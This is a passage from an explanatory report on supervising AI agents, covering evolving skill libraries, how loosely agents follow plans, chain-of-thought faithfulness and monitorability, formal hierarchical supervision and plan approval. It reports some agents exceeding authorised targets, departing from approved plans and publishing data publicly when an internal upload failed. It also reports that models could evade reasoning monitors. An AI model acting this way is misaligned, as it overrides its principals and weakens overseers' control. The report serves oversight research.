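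The rate also depends heavily on the test and the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in this study, but when OpenAI gave it difficult or impossible tasks without its usual safeguards, it went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer Astra model never did so in that test.

### How agents store and reuse skills

Most of these subgoals disappear when the task ends. But if the agent saves its solution, a subgoal it invented once can become a skill it uses for months. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs. Voyager saved working programs in a library and could call them from new programs.

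Later systems store skills in other forms too. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, covers functions, written instructions, workflow graphs and folders built around a text file named SKILL.md. The form matters to a supervisor because an engineer can run a stored program on test cases, whereas a model has to interpret a written instruction each time and may do so differently. *Externalization in LLM Agents* explains that a library in either form lets the agent assemble its behaviour from ready-made parts instead of working out every step again.

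*Selm* (2026) presents a system that improves the library while leaving the model itself unchanged. It works in a cycle:

1. For each new task, the system selects a few relevant skills and puts them in the text that the model reads before it starts.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The system uses the record of the attempt to edit the library. It can add a skill, revise one, raise or lower its confidence in one, or delete one.
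4. It scores the library by how well the agent performs with it.

Suppose the cloud-bill agent has such a library and in March adds a skill called retire-idle-server, which includes a backup step. In April a slow backup causes a run to fail, so the system revises the skill to skip backups for small disks. Later runs succeed, and confidence in the skill rises. By June the skill has the same name but can destroy data that the March version would have saved. If the score measures only completed tasks, losing that data will not lower it. An engineer who vetted the skill in March would need to check it again, just like the engineer who wrote "walks left" beside a robot's code 5.

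*SkillComposer* (2026) trains the model itself to create skills, improve them for particular kinds of task, and merge several into a more general one. The researchers select training examples by how much they change the agent's pass rate. Merging adds another difficulty for oversight. If an agent combined "retire idle servers" and "remove old disk copies" into "remove unused resources", the new skill could cover things that nobody had considered when reading the original two.

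Agents also combine skills without merging them. *SkillDAG* (2026) links skills in a graph so that an agent can find which ones depend on or conflict with each other. The graph becomes more useful as collections grow, and SkillNet, one collection the paper mentions, has more than 500,000 skills.

A growing skill library does not necessarily make an agent more capable. *SkillComposer* cites benchmark results in which carefully selected skills helped agents substantially, while skills that the agents wrote themselves gave no gain on average. *SkillLens* (2026) adds that agents use skills less reliably when they have to retrieve them from large, noisy collections.

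### Whether the agent follows its written plan

A written plan is useful to a supervisor only if it predicts what the agent will do. To test whether agents follow written plans, Oota and colleagues had three models write plans and then gave each plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. The model could read the plan but didn't have to follow it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the checkable steps in the stated order.

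The models followed 12% to 45% of their plans on household tasks in a simulated home, web tasks and software repairs, and 42% to 68% on a fourth set of tasks. They followed long plans least often. In the household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven (the cloud-bill plan has six), and none of the longer ones.

These percentages are rough. When two people checked 100 of the runs by hand, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Leaving a plan can also be sensible if the agent learns something new. But the test allowed extra actions between the steps, so an agent that completed all six steps of the cloud-bill plan and also deleted the old backups would pass.

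Software can make the agent follow the plan's structure, for instance by giving it one subgoal at a time. With hierarchical plans, this raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks from 48% to 84%.

Training gives agents habits that compete with the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by software-repair agents. The standard plan, which people had written, had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, change the code, and validate the change. The researchers scored each run on the share of phases that the agent carried out, the share in the right order, and how far it avoided other kinds of work. The overall score is the cube root of the product. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops would score

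(2/4 × 2/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, one model, Devstral-small, still went through most of the same phases. When they told it to change the code before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first. So some of its apparent plan-following is behavior it would show without the plan. But all four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and repeating it every five steps improved their results. The researchers suggest that the plan influences the models less as error messages and file contents pile up in the record.

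### Whether the stated reasoning produces the action

An agent's reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) defines this causally, requiring the model to generate the action through the written reasoning rather than alongside it.

Some tests have found large gaps between a model's written reasoning and what determines its answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the factors that influenced its answers as little as 25% of the time. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to begin its reasoning with a denial that humans cause climate change. Its final answer was almost identical to the original, with a similarity of 0.97, so the answer evidently did not depend on the written argument.

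Other experiments show that an agent's written reasoning affects what it does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide whether to move files, and the researchers built pairs of histories that differed only in whether the file was locked. One small model moved the locked file in 4 pairs when it used its own reasoning, and in 39 when it was given the reasoning written for the unlocked version.

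*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used simulated poker to test separately whether agents' decisions followed from their reasoning and whether their actions matched their decisions. Actions contradicted the stated decision only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning, partly because agents misapplied their own rules.

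These findings are compatible if the text matters most when the model needs it to work something out. A model may already know the usual answer about the climate, but it has to keep track of which file is locked. If so, a supervisor can trust the cloud-bill agent's statement that it will delete disk 12 more than its stated reasons.

Written reasoning also has an advantage over the latent subgoals that Kobayashi and colleagues found, because an agent can write "remove old backups" even if nobody has prepared a label for that subgoal. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), editing the written reasoning redirected an agent's preferences much more strongly than editing a hidden representation linked to how decisively it acted. But those preferences settled well before the reasoning ended, so the later sentences may describe a choice the agent had already made.

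A model's written reasoning is useful for oversight even though it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring this reasoning works far better than monitoring the model's actions and outputs alone. That advantage may be shrinking. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that such models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, although the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed them to do so.

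Outside users often see even less. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* notes that many newer models, including all the GPT and Gemini models it tested, show only a summary of their reasoning. If the cloud-bill agent wrote in its reasoning that it would remove old backups but the summary left this out, its supervisor would have to find the deletion among the 600 commands.

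## What a high-level description guarantees about the actions beneath it

A supervisor who doesn't want to search through 600 commands can approve a short description instead, such as "share the report with the finance team". But the agent could carry out that step in several ways. A refinement is one particular way of carrying out a high-level step in primitive actions. Suppose the agent has three:

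| Refinement | The finance team gets the report | Outsiders can read it at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Upload it to the internal drive and send the team a link | Yes | No |
| Email it as an attachment, which the mail server rejects as too large | No | No |
| Post it on a public website, send the team a link and take it down that evening | Yes | Yes |

### Some refinement and every refinement

Let R be the set of refinements the agent might use from the current state. For a refinement r, end(r) is the state in which it finishes, and path(r) is the set of states it passes through, including end(r). G is the set of goal states and F is the set of forbidden states.

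Someone who is planning needs at least one refinement that reaches the goal:

∃ r ∈ R : end(r) ∈ G

Someone who is overseeing the agent needs every refinement to avoid the forbidden states:

∀ r ∈ R : path(r) ∩ F = ∅

In the example, the planner's condition holds because the internal drive works, but the public website makes the overseer's condition fail. The overseer's condition has to cover the whole path because the third refinement leaves no public copy by evening. Someone who inspected only the final state would see that the team had the report and the website was empty.

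The gap between the conditions widens as plans get longer. If each of the six steps in the cloud-bill plan had three refinements, the agent could carry out the plan in 3⁶ = 729 ways. The planner needs only one of them to work. If one refinement of each step were unsafe, only 2⁶ = 64 of the 729, or about 9%, would contain no unsafe step.

A well-trained agent might use the internal drive nearly every time, but its choice depends on circumstances. In the incident at Anthropic, Claude turned to a public website only after its upload to the internal drive had failed.

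An agent that does nothing satisfies the overseer's condition, so that condition is not enough by itself. A useful approval covers a smaller set of refinements, all of which avoid F and at least one of which reaches G. Ruling out the public website would produce such a set here.

### What planning research guarantees

A hierarchical planner first finds an abstract plan that ignores some details, then refines it by filling them in. If no refinement works, the planner has to go back and find another abstract plan. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) examines hierarchies in which this never happens. A hierarchy has the property if the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one, provided the problem has a concrete solution. The paper also gives sufficient conditions that a program can check quickly.

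Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call this a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". They therefore model hierarchies in which an abstract solution is workable only with some probability p. Such a hierarchy can be good enough for planning, which needs only one workable candidate, but poor for oversight, which needs every candidate to be safe. If p is 0.5 and the planner has three independent candidates, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If each candidate independently had a 50% chance of being safe, all three would be safe with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%.

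Downward refinement is also useful to an overseer because, without it, an agent may have to depart from the approved plan. The planners that Bacchus and Yang studied reach a dead end while still searching, before any action is taken, whereas the cloud-bill agent discovers its problem with large files only in step 4, after it has deleted servers.

Later planning research introduced an "angelic" semantics for high-level actions. It describes a high-level plan by the set of states that some refinement can reach, and it assumes that the planning agent will settle the open choices in its own best interest, as a helpful angel would. Because the exact set may be hard to compute, the planner uses two approximations. The lower set L contains only states that some refinement can definitely reach, while the upper set U contains every reachable state and perhaps others. The plan can succeed if L contains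 a goal state, and it can't if U contains none. The planner can therefore often tell whether a plan can succeed without working out any primitive actions.

An overseer could use the same two sets to decide how closely to look at a step:

- If U contains no forbidden state, every refinement is safe and the overseer can approve the step as it stands.
- If L contains a forbidden state, some refinement is harmful and the overseer should reject or restrict the step.
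- If neither is true, the overseer needs a more detailed description.

This works only if the states record lasting facts, such as "the report has been public", because L and U describe only the states in which refinements end. In the cloud-bill plan, the step that lists the company's paid services only reads data, so an overseer could approve it without inspecting the actions beneath it. The step that moves old files could end with some of them missing, so the overseer has reason to inspect its actions.

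The angelic assumption is unsuitable for safety because the refinement that best serves the agent's objective may be harmful. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing in few steps might do best by posting the report publicly. A cautious overseer instead assumes that the agent may pick the worst refinement, which computer scientists call demonic choice.

So far, somebody has had to describe the high-level steps. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, explains how an agent can build the descriptions from its own skills. A symbol is the name of a test and stands for the set of states that pass it. In the simplest case, where an option ends in the same set of states wherever it began, the agent needs two symbols per option: one for its start set I and one for its effect set E, which contains every state in which it may end. Option 2 can follow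 option 1 if

E₁ ⊆ I₂

so that wherever option 1 ends, option 2 can begin. Symbols of this kind are necessary and sufficient for planning with those options.

Konidaris describes a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It starts with five motor skills, combines two of them into "grab-apple", and ends with a single skill, "swap-apple". At that level, the description of the world includes only whether the apple is in box 1 or box 2. The hierarchy has the downward refinement property, because a policy at a high level is also a policy at every level below it. But suppose a glass stands between the boxes. The top level has no symbol for the glass, so a person who approves "swap-apple" can't tell from the description whether the arm will knock it over.

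An overseer may therefore need different symbols from a planner. In the simplest case, once the agent knows which skills can follow which, it can discard the tests behind the symbols. An overseer would want to keep those tests, because they are the only way to check whether an effect set includes states where the backups are gone.

### A theorem about supervising at the high level

*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) gives the conditions under which a person can state a rule at the high level and be sure it will hold for the actions beneath. Its results are mathematical proofs rather than experiments.

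In this theory, a supervisor is a component that observes what the agent has done so far and blocks some of its next actions so that the whole run satisfies a specification. Some actions are uncontrollable, meaning the supervisor can't block them. Banihashemi (2017) explains in *Online and Hierarchical Agent Supervision* that these often come from the agent's dealings with outside resources or belong to a part of its behaviour that must stay autonomous.

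A specification is controllable if an uncontrollable action can never take the agent outside it. More exactly, if an action sequence w begins a run that the specification allows, and the agent could follow w with an uncontrollable action u, then w followed by u must also begin an allowed run. The maximally permissive supervisor allows the largest controllable set of runs that satisfy the specification.

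The paper's example is a priority package that must travel from a warehouse to a café without delay. The first road leads to a junction, L1. From there, road a leads to L2 and road c to L3, both of which connect to the café. At L3, bad weather or road maintenance may delay the package, and nobody can prevent that. Taking road c doesn't itself break the rule against delay, but the supervisor has to block it because a delay can't be ruled out afterwards.

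At the high level, the agent chooses among four routes and an action called "deliver". Route A covers the first road and road a. Route B covers the rest of the way, from L2 to the café, and the agent can take road b1 or, at night, road b2. Route C goes to L3, and route D continues from there. A supervisor that works with routes permits one run (route A, route B, deliver), while one that works with roads permits two because it leaves the choice between b1 and b2 open.

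Five conditions connect the two levels:

1. A refinement mapping links their vocabularies. It assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fact. "Deliver" means unloading the package and then getting a signature. "Delayed" means delayed by weather or by maintenance.
2. The two models match, a relation called m-bisimulation. They agree on every high-level fact at the start. A high-level action is possible exactly when its program can run to completion, and the models agree again afterwards.
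3. The agent is monitorable. It does nothing except carry out refinements of high-level actions, one after another, without mixing the actions of one refinement into another.
4. Each complete run translates back into only one sequence of high-level actions. A finished refinement of one action can't also be a refinement of another or the beginning of one, and it can't continue into a longer refinement of the same action. Every refinement contains at least one low-level action.
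5. The high-level labels "controllable" and "uncontrollable" are accurate. The paper calls this local controllability.

For planning, it is enough that the models match. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, show that if the high-level model implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves some result, then some executable refinement of that sequence achieves it too. Matching also means that all finished refinements of an action agree on the high-level facts, but they can differ in everything else. If the café objected to night driving, the high-level model in the example could not express the rule, because it describes both b1 and b2 as "route B".

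The fourth condition can fail in ordinary cases. For example, it fails if the cloud-bill agent has a "pause server" skill that consists of a single stop command, because retire-idle-server can begin with the same command.

The paper illustrates the need for local controllability with three high-level actions:

m(α) = a; u₁  m(β) = a; u₂  m(γ) = b

The supervisor can block a and b but not u₁ or u₂. Since α and β both begin with a, and either u₁ or u₂ may follow, the supervisor can't prevent β without also preventing α. At the high level, however, all three actions look controllable, so a person might allow α and forbid β. For instance, α might be "share internally" and β "share publicly". Both begin with an upload to the same drive, and the drive's settings determine who can see the file. Approving the first and forbidding the second would achieve nothing unless somebody fixed the settings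 beforehand.

Local controllability excludes such cases. It requires that, at any point in a run, a set of high-level actions is controllable exactly when some controllable set of low-level sequences refines those actions and no others. The supervisor must also be able to stop the agent at the high level exactly when it can do so at the low level.

If the conditions hold, the main theorem follows. Take any rule stated as a high-level program. Compute the maximally permissive supervisor for its low-level translation, and translate the runs it allows back into high-level actions. The result is exactly the set of runs that the high-level supervisor allows:

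m⁻¹(runs of the low-level supervisor) = runs of the high-level supervisor

A second theorem shows that the low-level supervisor can be built by first computing the high-level supervisor and then working out which refinements to allow for each step it permits. This produces the same complete runs as a search through all low-level sequences. For a plan with six steps and three possible refinements per step, this could mean examining 18 refinements, one step at a time, instead of 729 combinations.

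This meets the overseer's condition for any rule that the high-level vocabulary can express. The supervisor removes only the refinements it must to make every remaining run obey the rule. The guarantee depends on the five conditions, though, and Banihashemi and colleagues leave a method for verifying local controllability to future work. They also mostly assume complete information about the agent's situation, which an agent exploring an unfamiliar cloud account doesn't have.

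### Which conditions fail when the agent invents its skills

The refinement mapping is the first thing missing. If an agent writes "tidy storage" in its plan, nobody has recorded which commands the phrase covers, so nobody can check the other conditions.

A language model could help write the high-level description. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o 35 detailed planning problems and asked it to simplify each one for a stated purpose. For example, it might merge entering a username and entering a password into "log in", or combine booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb into "book accommodation". GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as a room's view, but more when it had to merge actions. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably do better. But the researchers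 did not ask for a refinement mapping or formally verify the results, and they started from complete descriptions of the low-level actions, which an invented skill usually lacks. Even a correct simplification can hide details that matter. A company that forbids Airbnb bookings could not enforce its rule if the description said only "book accommodation".

Robotics researchers have tried different ways of connecting skills to symbols. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applies the procedure that Konidaris describes to skills that a robot discovered for itself. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) instead learns skills that fit symbols fixed in advance, such as "the hand is empty". In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), the system learns both skills and symbols from raw demonstrations. Fixing the symbols in advance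 suits oversight best because people keep the vocabulary they use to state their rules. Quartey's robot skills predict their symbolic effects while they generate movements, so a monitor can check the predictions against what happens. None of these methods covers an effect that has no symbol.

Even a correct mapping can go out of date. Konidaris points out that adding new high-level skills must result in a new representation. A revision to an old skill is harder to notice. For instance, the April change to retire-idle-server made the description "server gone, backup kept" false for small disks.

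An agent with access to a command line can also act outside its named skills. If it deletes old backups between steps 3 and 4, that command belongs to no high-level action, and the agent is no longer monitorable. Subagents that work at the same time mix their commands, which also violates the theorem's assumptions. A skill learned by trial and reward may hand part of the job to an outside service that nobody can stop, in which case local controllability fails.

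### What testing and enforcement can restore

Engineers can repair some of these failures, but others depend on what people thought to include in the model:

| Condition | How an invented skill breaks it | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Known mapping | Nobody has recorded which commands the name covers | People list the permitted commands, and software blocks the rest |
| Matching models | A revision changes the skill's effects | Engineers freeze the version and test each new one |
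| Monitorable agent | The agent acts outside its skills | Software refuses every command that belongs to no approved skill |
| One translation per run | Two skills begin with the same commands | Software logs when each skill starts and ends |
| Local controllability | An unstoppable event follows a permitted action | Engineers add a later step that software can still refuse |
| Vocabulary that covers the harm | The model has no word for the lost data | People add the missing fact, if they think of it |

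Testing suits the planner's condition better than the overseer's, because one successful run proves that some refinement works, but a thousand harmless runs don't prove that every refinement is harmless. A single harmful run is enough to disprove it. In angelic semantics, tests add states to L, while the overseer needs U. An engineer can still check every refinement if a skill has only a few, as a short stored program with three branches does. For a skill that a model interprets afresh each time, statistical tests can only estimate how often it goes wrong.

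Enforcement removes options, so it doesn't depend on predicting which one the agent will choose. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the idea of a supervisor to the tool calls of a language-model agent. The harness can refuse the agent's calls but not tool results, human decisions or incidents. It tracks the situation with a Petri net, a model in which actions use up and produce marks that stand for things such as approvals or units of budget.

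To decide which calls to permit, a program starts with all the situations that people have not forbidden. It removes any from which an uncontrollable event could lead to a forbidden or already removed situation. It also removes any from which the agent could no longer finish. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. The harness then refuses any call that would lead to a removed situation.

Gu and Zhu tried this on an agent that releases software. A release must not go live after an incident has frozen all releases. They found that the agent can deploy safely only if the supervisor can still refuse an action after the rollout has begun. Otherwise, an incident could occur after the rollout begins and the release would still go live. Splitting the rollout into two phases solves this problem, and an engineer could repair a skill that breaks local controllability in the same way.

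The marks also make approvals more precise. If each execution uses up one mark, then

unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − executions ≥ 0

and the agent can't use one approval twice. A standing permission corresponds to a mark that the harness checks but doesn't remove. The mark can also carry a digest, a short code computed from the exact contents of the approved item. If a company attached digests to its skills, an approval of March's retire-idle-server would not cover April's version.

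The harness doesn't need to know the agent's own skills, because it works with actions that people have defined. But the guarantee holds in practice only under four assumptions, and Gu and Zhu describe what can go wrong without each of them:

- The model must start out correct. Otherwise it might contain an approval that no human gave.
- It must stay in step with the real system. The software that matches tool calls to the model might mistake deleting the production database for deleting a test copy.
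- The list of forbidden situations must be complete. If people leave out a credential leak, the harness won't prevent one.
- Every important action and outside event must pass through the harness. An agent that can reach the deployment service directly from a command line avoids the check altogether.

Engineers can block direct access by isolating the agent and keeping its credentials in a separate program, but the list of forbidden situations includes only those people thought of. The supervisor also doesn't check the contents of a permitted call. It could confirm that the agent has one unused approval for "share the report" and still let the agent send the file to the wrong address, unless a separate check examines the recipient.

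## Approving plans before execution

The harness that Gu and Zhu describe can check that an approval exists, but a person still has to decide whether to give it. Often the person makes that decision once, before the work begins. The agent drafts a plan, and the person accepts it, edits it or sends it back with comments. The agent carries out the accepted version. In the cloud-bill case, a manager would read six steps, perhaps strike out the discount contract, and leave the 600 commands to the agent.

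The argument for this arrangement is mostly about timing. The manager has just set the task and remembers what it is for. The agent hasn't deleted anything yet, so the manager can still change the plan with a few words. The manager also has only one decision to make and can give it full attention. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly reasoned that it is better to settle a design at the start than to change the code later.

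### Holding the agent to the plan

An approval is worth little if the agent can abandon the plan at step 2, and the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from plans they were free to ignore. Plan-bound execution takes away that freedom. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, describe such a system for assistants that use outside apps. The name stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases:

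1. A language model reads the user's request and writes an abstract plan in the form of a short program. It doesn't see which apps the user has installed, so a malicious app can't influence the plan. If the request is to summarise a document, the program might call an imaginary "document loader" and pass the result to an imaginary "text summariser".
2. The system matches each imaginary app with an installed one. If several would do, it prefers a combination that needs fewer privileges. It also checks where data may go. For example, it rejects a plan that emails bank details if the email app has clearance for personal data but not for financial data.
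3. The system runs each app in isolation and passes data between apps only as the program specifies.

Li and colleagues call the abstract plan a hard constraint on what the system can do afterwards. Any property that follows from the abstract plan alone holds whichever apps are chosen. Overseers need this kind of guarantee, but it covers only the order of the calls and the flow of data between them. If an app returns the wrong list of idle servers, the next app will delete the wrong servers.

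The researchers designed ACE to resist malicious apps, and it has no step for human approval of the plan. But a person could approve the plan after the first phase, and the approval would apply to a program the agent can't rewrite.

The drawback is that such a system can't improvise. Its program may contain branches and loops, but the planner has to write them in advance. If the system finds no permitted combination of apps, it stops with an error. Under a fixed plan, the cloud-bill agent could continue after the storage rejected its large files only if the plan included a branch for compressing them. Otherwise it would have to stop, with the idle servers already gone and the bill only partly reduced. Wang and colleagues argue that no authorisation fixed at the start can be a complete solution, because new subgoals emerge during the work and outside conditions change unpredictably.

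The agent's developer therefore has to decide what happens when a plan fails. The agent could ask the manager to approve a revised step. This keeps the approval meaningful, but it brings back the interruptions, and by then the manager may be thinking about something else. The agent could also revise the plan by itself, but then the plan the manager approved no longer describes the work. A compromise is to list in the plan the changes the agent may make alone, such as compressing files but not deleting them, though this only helps with problems that somebody foresaw.

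### What rejection rates can show

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The company sees this as evidence that people examine plans more closely and that approving single actions can become a habit.

But plans may be wrong more often than single commands. A plan combines many choices, and a user who dislikes any one of them has a reason to reject it, while most single commands are routine and deserve approval. A rejection may also mean only that the plan is nearly right and one step needs to change.

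The two rates also count different things. A task might have one plan but dozens of permission requests. If a user had a 3% chance of rejecting each request, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting at least one in a task with 16 requests would be

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So it is possible that people object to something in a task about as often at either level.

More importantly, a rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad proposals people accept. If f is the share of plans that are flawed, c the share of flawed plans that people reject, and w the share of sound plans that they reject, then

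rejection rate = f · c + (1 − f) · w

The share of plans that reviewers reject doesn't show how well they spot flawed ones. If 45% of plans are flawed, careful reviewers who reject 80% of the flawed plans and 5% of the sound ones will reject about 39% overall, the same share as reviewers who reject 39% at random. To tell these groups apart, researchers have to show people proposals whose quality is already known. Anthropic did this for single commands, and its testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A smaller academic experiment provides some evidence for plans.

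### An experiment with flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 online participants six simulated everyday tasks to complete with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant's plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three.

The experiment had a 2×2 design. About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the rest had to accept it as it was. In each half, some participants saw each action during execution before the assistant took it, and could approve it, give feedback or specify another action. The four groups had between 60 and 64 members each.

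For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. They counted a participant's trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. The table shows the lowest and highest group averages for each task:

| Task | Original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct outcomes, no say in execution | Correct outcomes, with a say |
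|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | Flawed | 0.11–0.27 | 0–10% | 0–13% |
| 2. Repay a credit card | Flawed | 0.11–0.21 | 66–78% | 72–75% |
| 3. Book a TV repair | Flawed | 0.03–0.10 | 36–44% | 42–52% |
| 4. Change an alarm | Correct | 0.80–0.97 | 75–95% | 82–89% |
| 5. Book flights | Correct | 0.82–0.90 | 92–98% | 90–91% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 0.75–0.85 | 3–6% | 22–23% |

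Across all six tasks, calibrated trust averaged about 0.50 in every group. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 0.50, because half of the original plans were flawed. The results for individual tasks suggest that most participants trusted nearly every plan. Being able to edit plans didn't make them more discerning overall. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

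The details of the flaws matter, though. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both under one main step. The assistant could take only one action per main step, so it left out the second transaction. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number. The repair plan ended with an unnecessary step that matched none of the available actions, so the assistant submitted the repair request twice.

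These plans all had the right aim. To find the flaws, participants had to predict how the assistant would turn each step into an action. A tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step, but someone who understands a task can still overlook such a rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would overlook a plan with the wrong aim.

The scoring also understates how well participants judged the credit card task. When the assistant worked alone, it got the right result 78% of the time despite the flaw, so people who expected a correct outcome were usually right. The clearest failure of judgement was on the currency task, where most participants trusted the original plan even though it never worked.

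Some participants who could edit the plan split the overloaded step, and the share of correct outcomes rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. Those who could control only the execution couldn't add a step once the assistant had started, even if they noticed that the second transaction was missing.

But editing lowered the average quality of the plans overall, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. It made all three correct plans worse. In the alarm task, the success rate was 89% to 95% with the original plan and 75% to 82% among people who could edit it. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button only 183 times, and deleting a line that looks redundant may remove a detail the assistant needs later. Taking part in planning also increased participants' mental effort and frustration and lowered their confidence in the plan.

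The trip to Japan, by contrast, went wrong during execution. The plan was correct and included a step in which the assistant would show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose. When the assistant ran by itself, it chose for the user, usually picking an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users who took part in the execution could correct this, which raised the success rate from 3–6%, but only to 22–23%.

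Of 717 runs in which the plan had the top rating, 235 ended with a wrong result. In 48.9% of the failed runs, the assistant chose the right type of action but gave it a wrong parameter, such as a wrong date or amount. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. In the remaining 2.6%, it chose the wrong type of action. All these errors occurred after someone would have approved the plan.

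GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and current models would make far fewer mistakes of this kind. The finding that people trust a tidy, plausible plan probably depends less on the model. But the paid participants were handling imaginary money and earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, so a manager whose own servers were at stake might read plans more carefully.

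### Consent in the cockpit

Professional pilots have similar difficulties with equipment they know well. In aviation, "management by consent" means that an automated system may propose an action but can't take it until the pilot agrees. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict that a pilot should notice before agreeing. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong or impossible, such as one to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an undesirable way.

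In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this partly to poor feedback from the system and partly to the difficulty of predicting what it would do.

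*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete all the altitude limits stored for an approach when the pilot selects a different runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the pilot to observe the limits. Pilots often miss the deletion because they look at particular instruments to confirm the changes they expect, and they don't expect this one. A manager who approved "retire idle servers" might likewise check that the servers had gone, but not whether the backups had gone too.

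Automation can also make a wrong goal harder to notice. Olson describes a simulator study of a system that loaded instructions from air traffic control directly into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. They also knew less about the current state of the aircraft, so they were slower to correct the unexpected climb. An agent that drafts the whole plan may have a similar effect, because the manager no longer has to do the thinking that would have exposed a mistake.

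### Writing the plan together

Some developers stay more involved by writing the plan with the agent, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning. These developers question the agent's draft, tell it which of several approaches to use, and sometimes write the most important piece of code themselves. They also divide the work into small parts that they can test separately. One developer learned to do this after an agent working alone made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then made a different one hours later.

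The developers found it hard to judge how much detail to include. A human colleague would usually infer that a program has to be secure and easy to maintain, but an agent given a vague plan may overlook such constraints. Developers often don't know in advance what they need to spell out, and at some point writing the instructions takes more effort than the agent saves. One developer said, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code," and gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might just add T to the list of stops, but the program also needs a setting for the length of the break.

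After putting so much work into a plan, several developers treated it as an accurate account of what the agent had done. They reviewed the plan instead of the code, and most rarely watched the agent at work. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. This is risky when agents follow their plans as loosely as they did in the tests by Oota and colleagues. It may have caused few problems for these developers because they mostly delegated small tasks and could test the results. Twelve of the 17 also worked for the same company, and the interviews covered how they planned but didn't measure how many errors they caught.

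### Errors that a plan can reveal

A reviewer can catch an error in a plan only if the text contains some sign of it. In the cloud-bill case, the manager can see the discount contract in step 5 and remove it. If the plan doesn't mention the rule against outages, a manager who remembers the rule can add it. Plan approval is best suited to catching wrong aims and missing constraints like these, although the pilots' results suggest that reviewers will miss some of them, particularly when rushed.

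Approving a plan can't catch a wrong server number in a delete command if the agent hasn't chosen the number yet. It also can't catch a subgoal that the agent invents later, such as deleting files that a new storage system rejects. Somebody has to check such a subgoal when it appears, or software has to stop the agent from pursuing it.

A more detailed plan would reveal some of the hidden errors. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, so that people can see what their edits would change. They also suggest that the agent could first carry out the task in a simulation, and a person could then review the plan and the results. The cloud-bill agent might list every server it planned to delete and when each was last used, and an engineer could spot one that the company still needed. However, the manager would have more to read, and the preview would be only as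 accurate as the simulation. If the simulated storage accepted files of any size, the agent would still discover the problem in step 4, after the manager had approved the plan.

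## Approving skills: when they are learned, stored and reused

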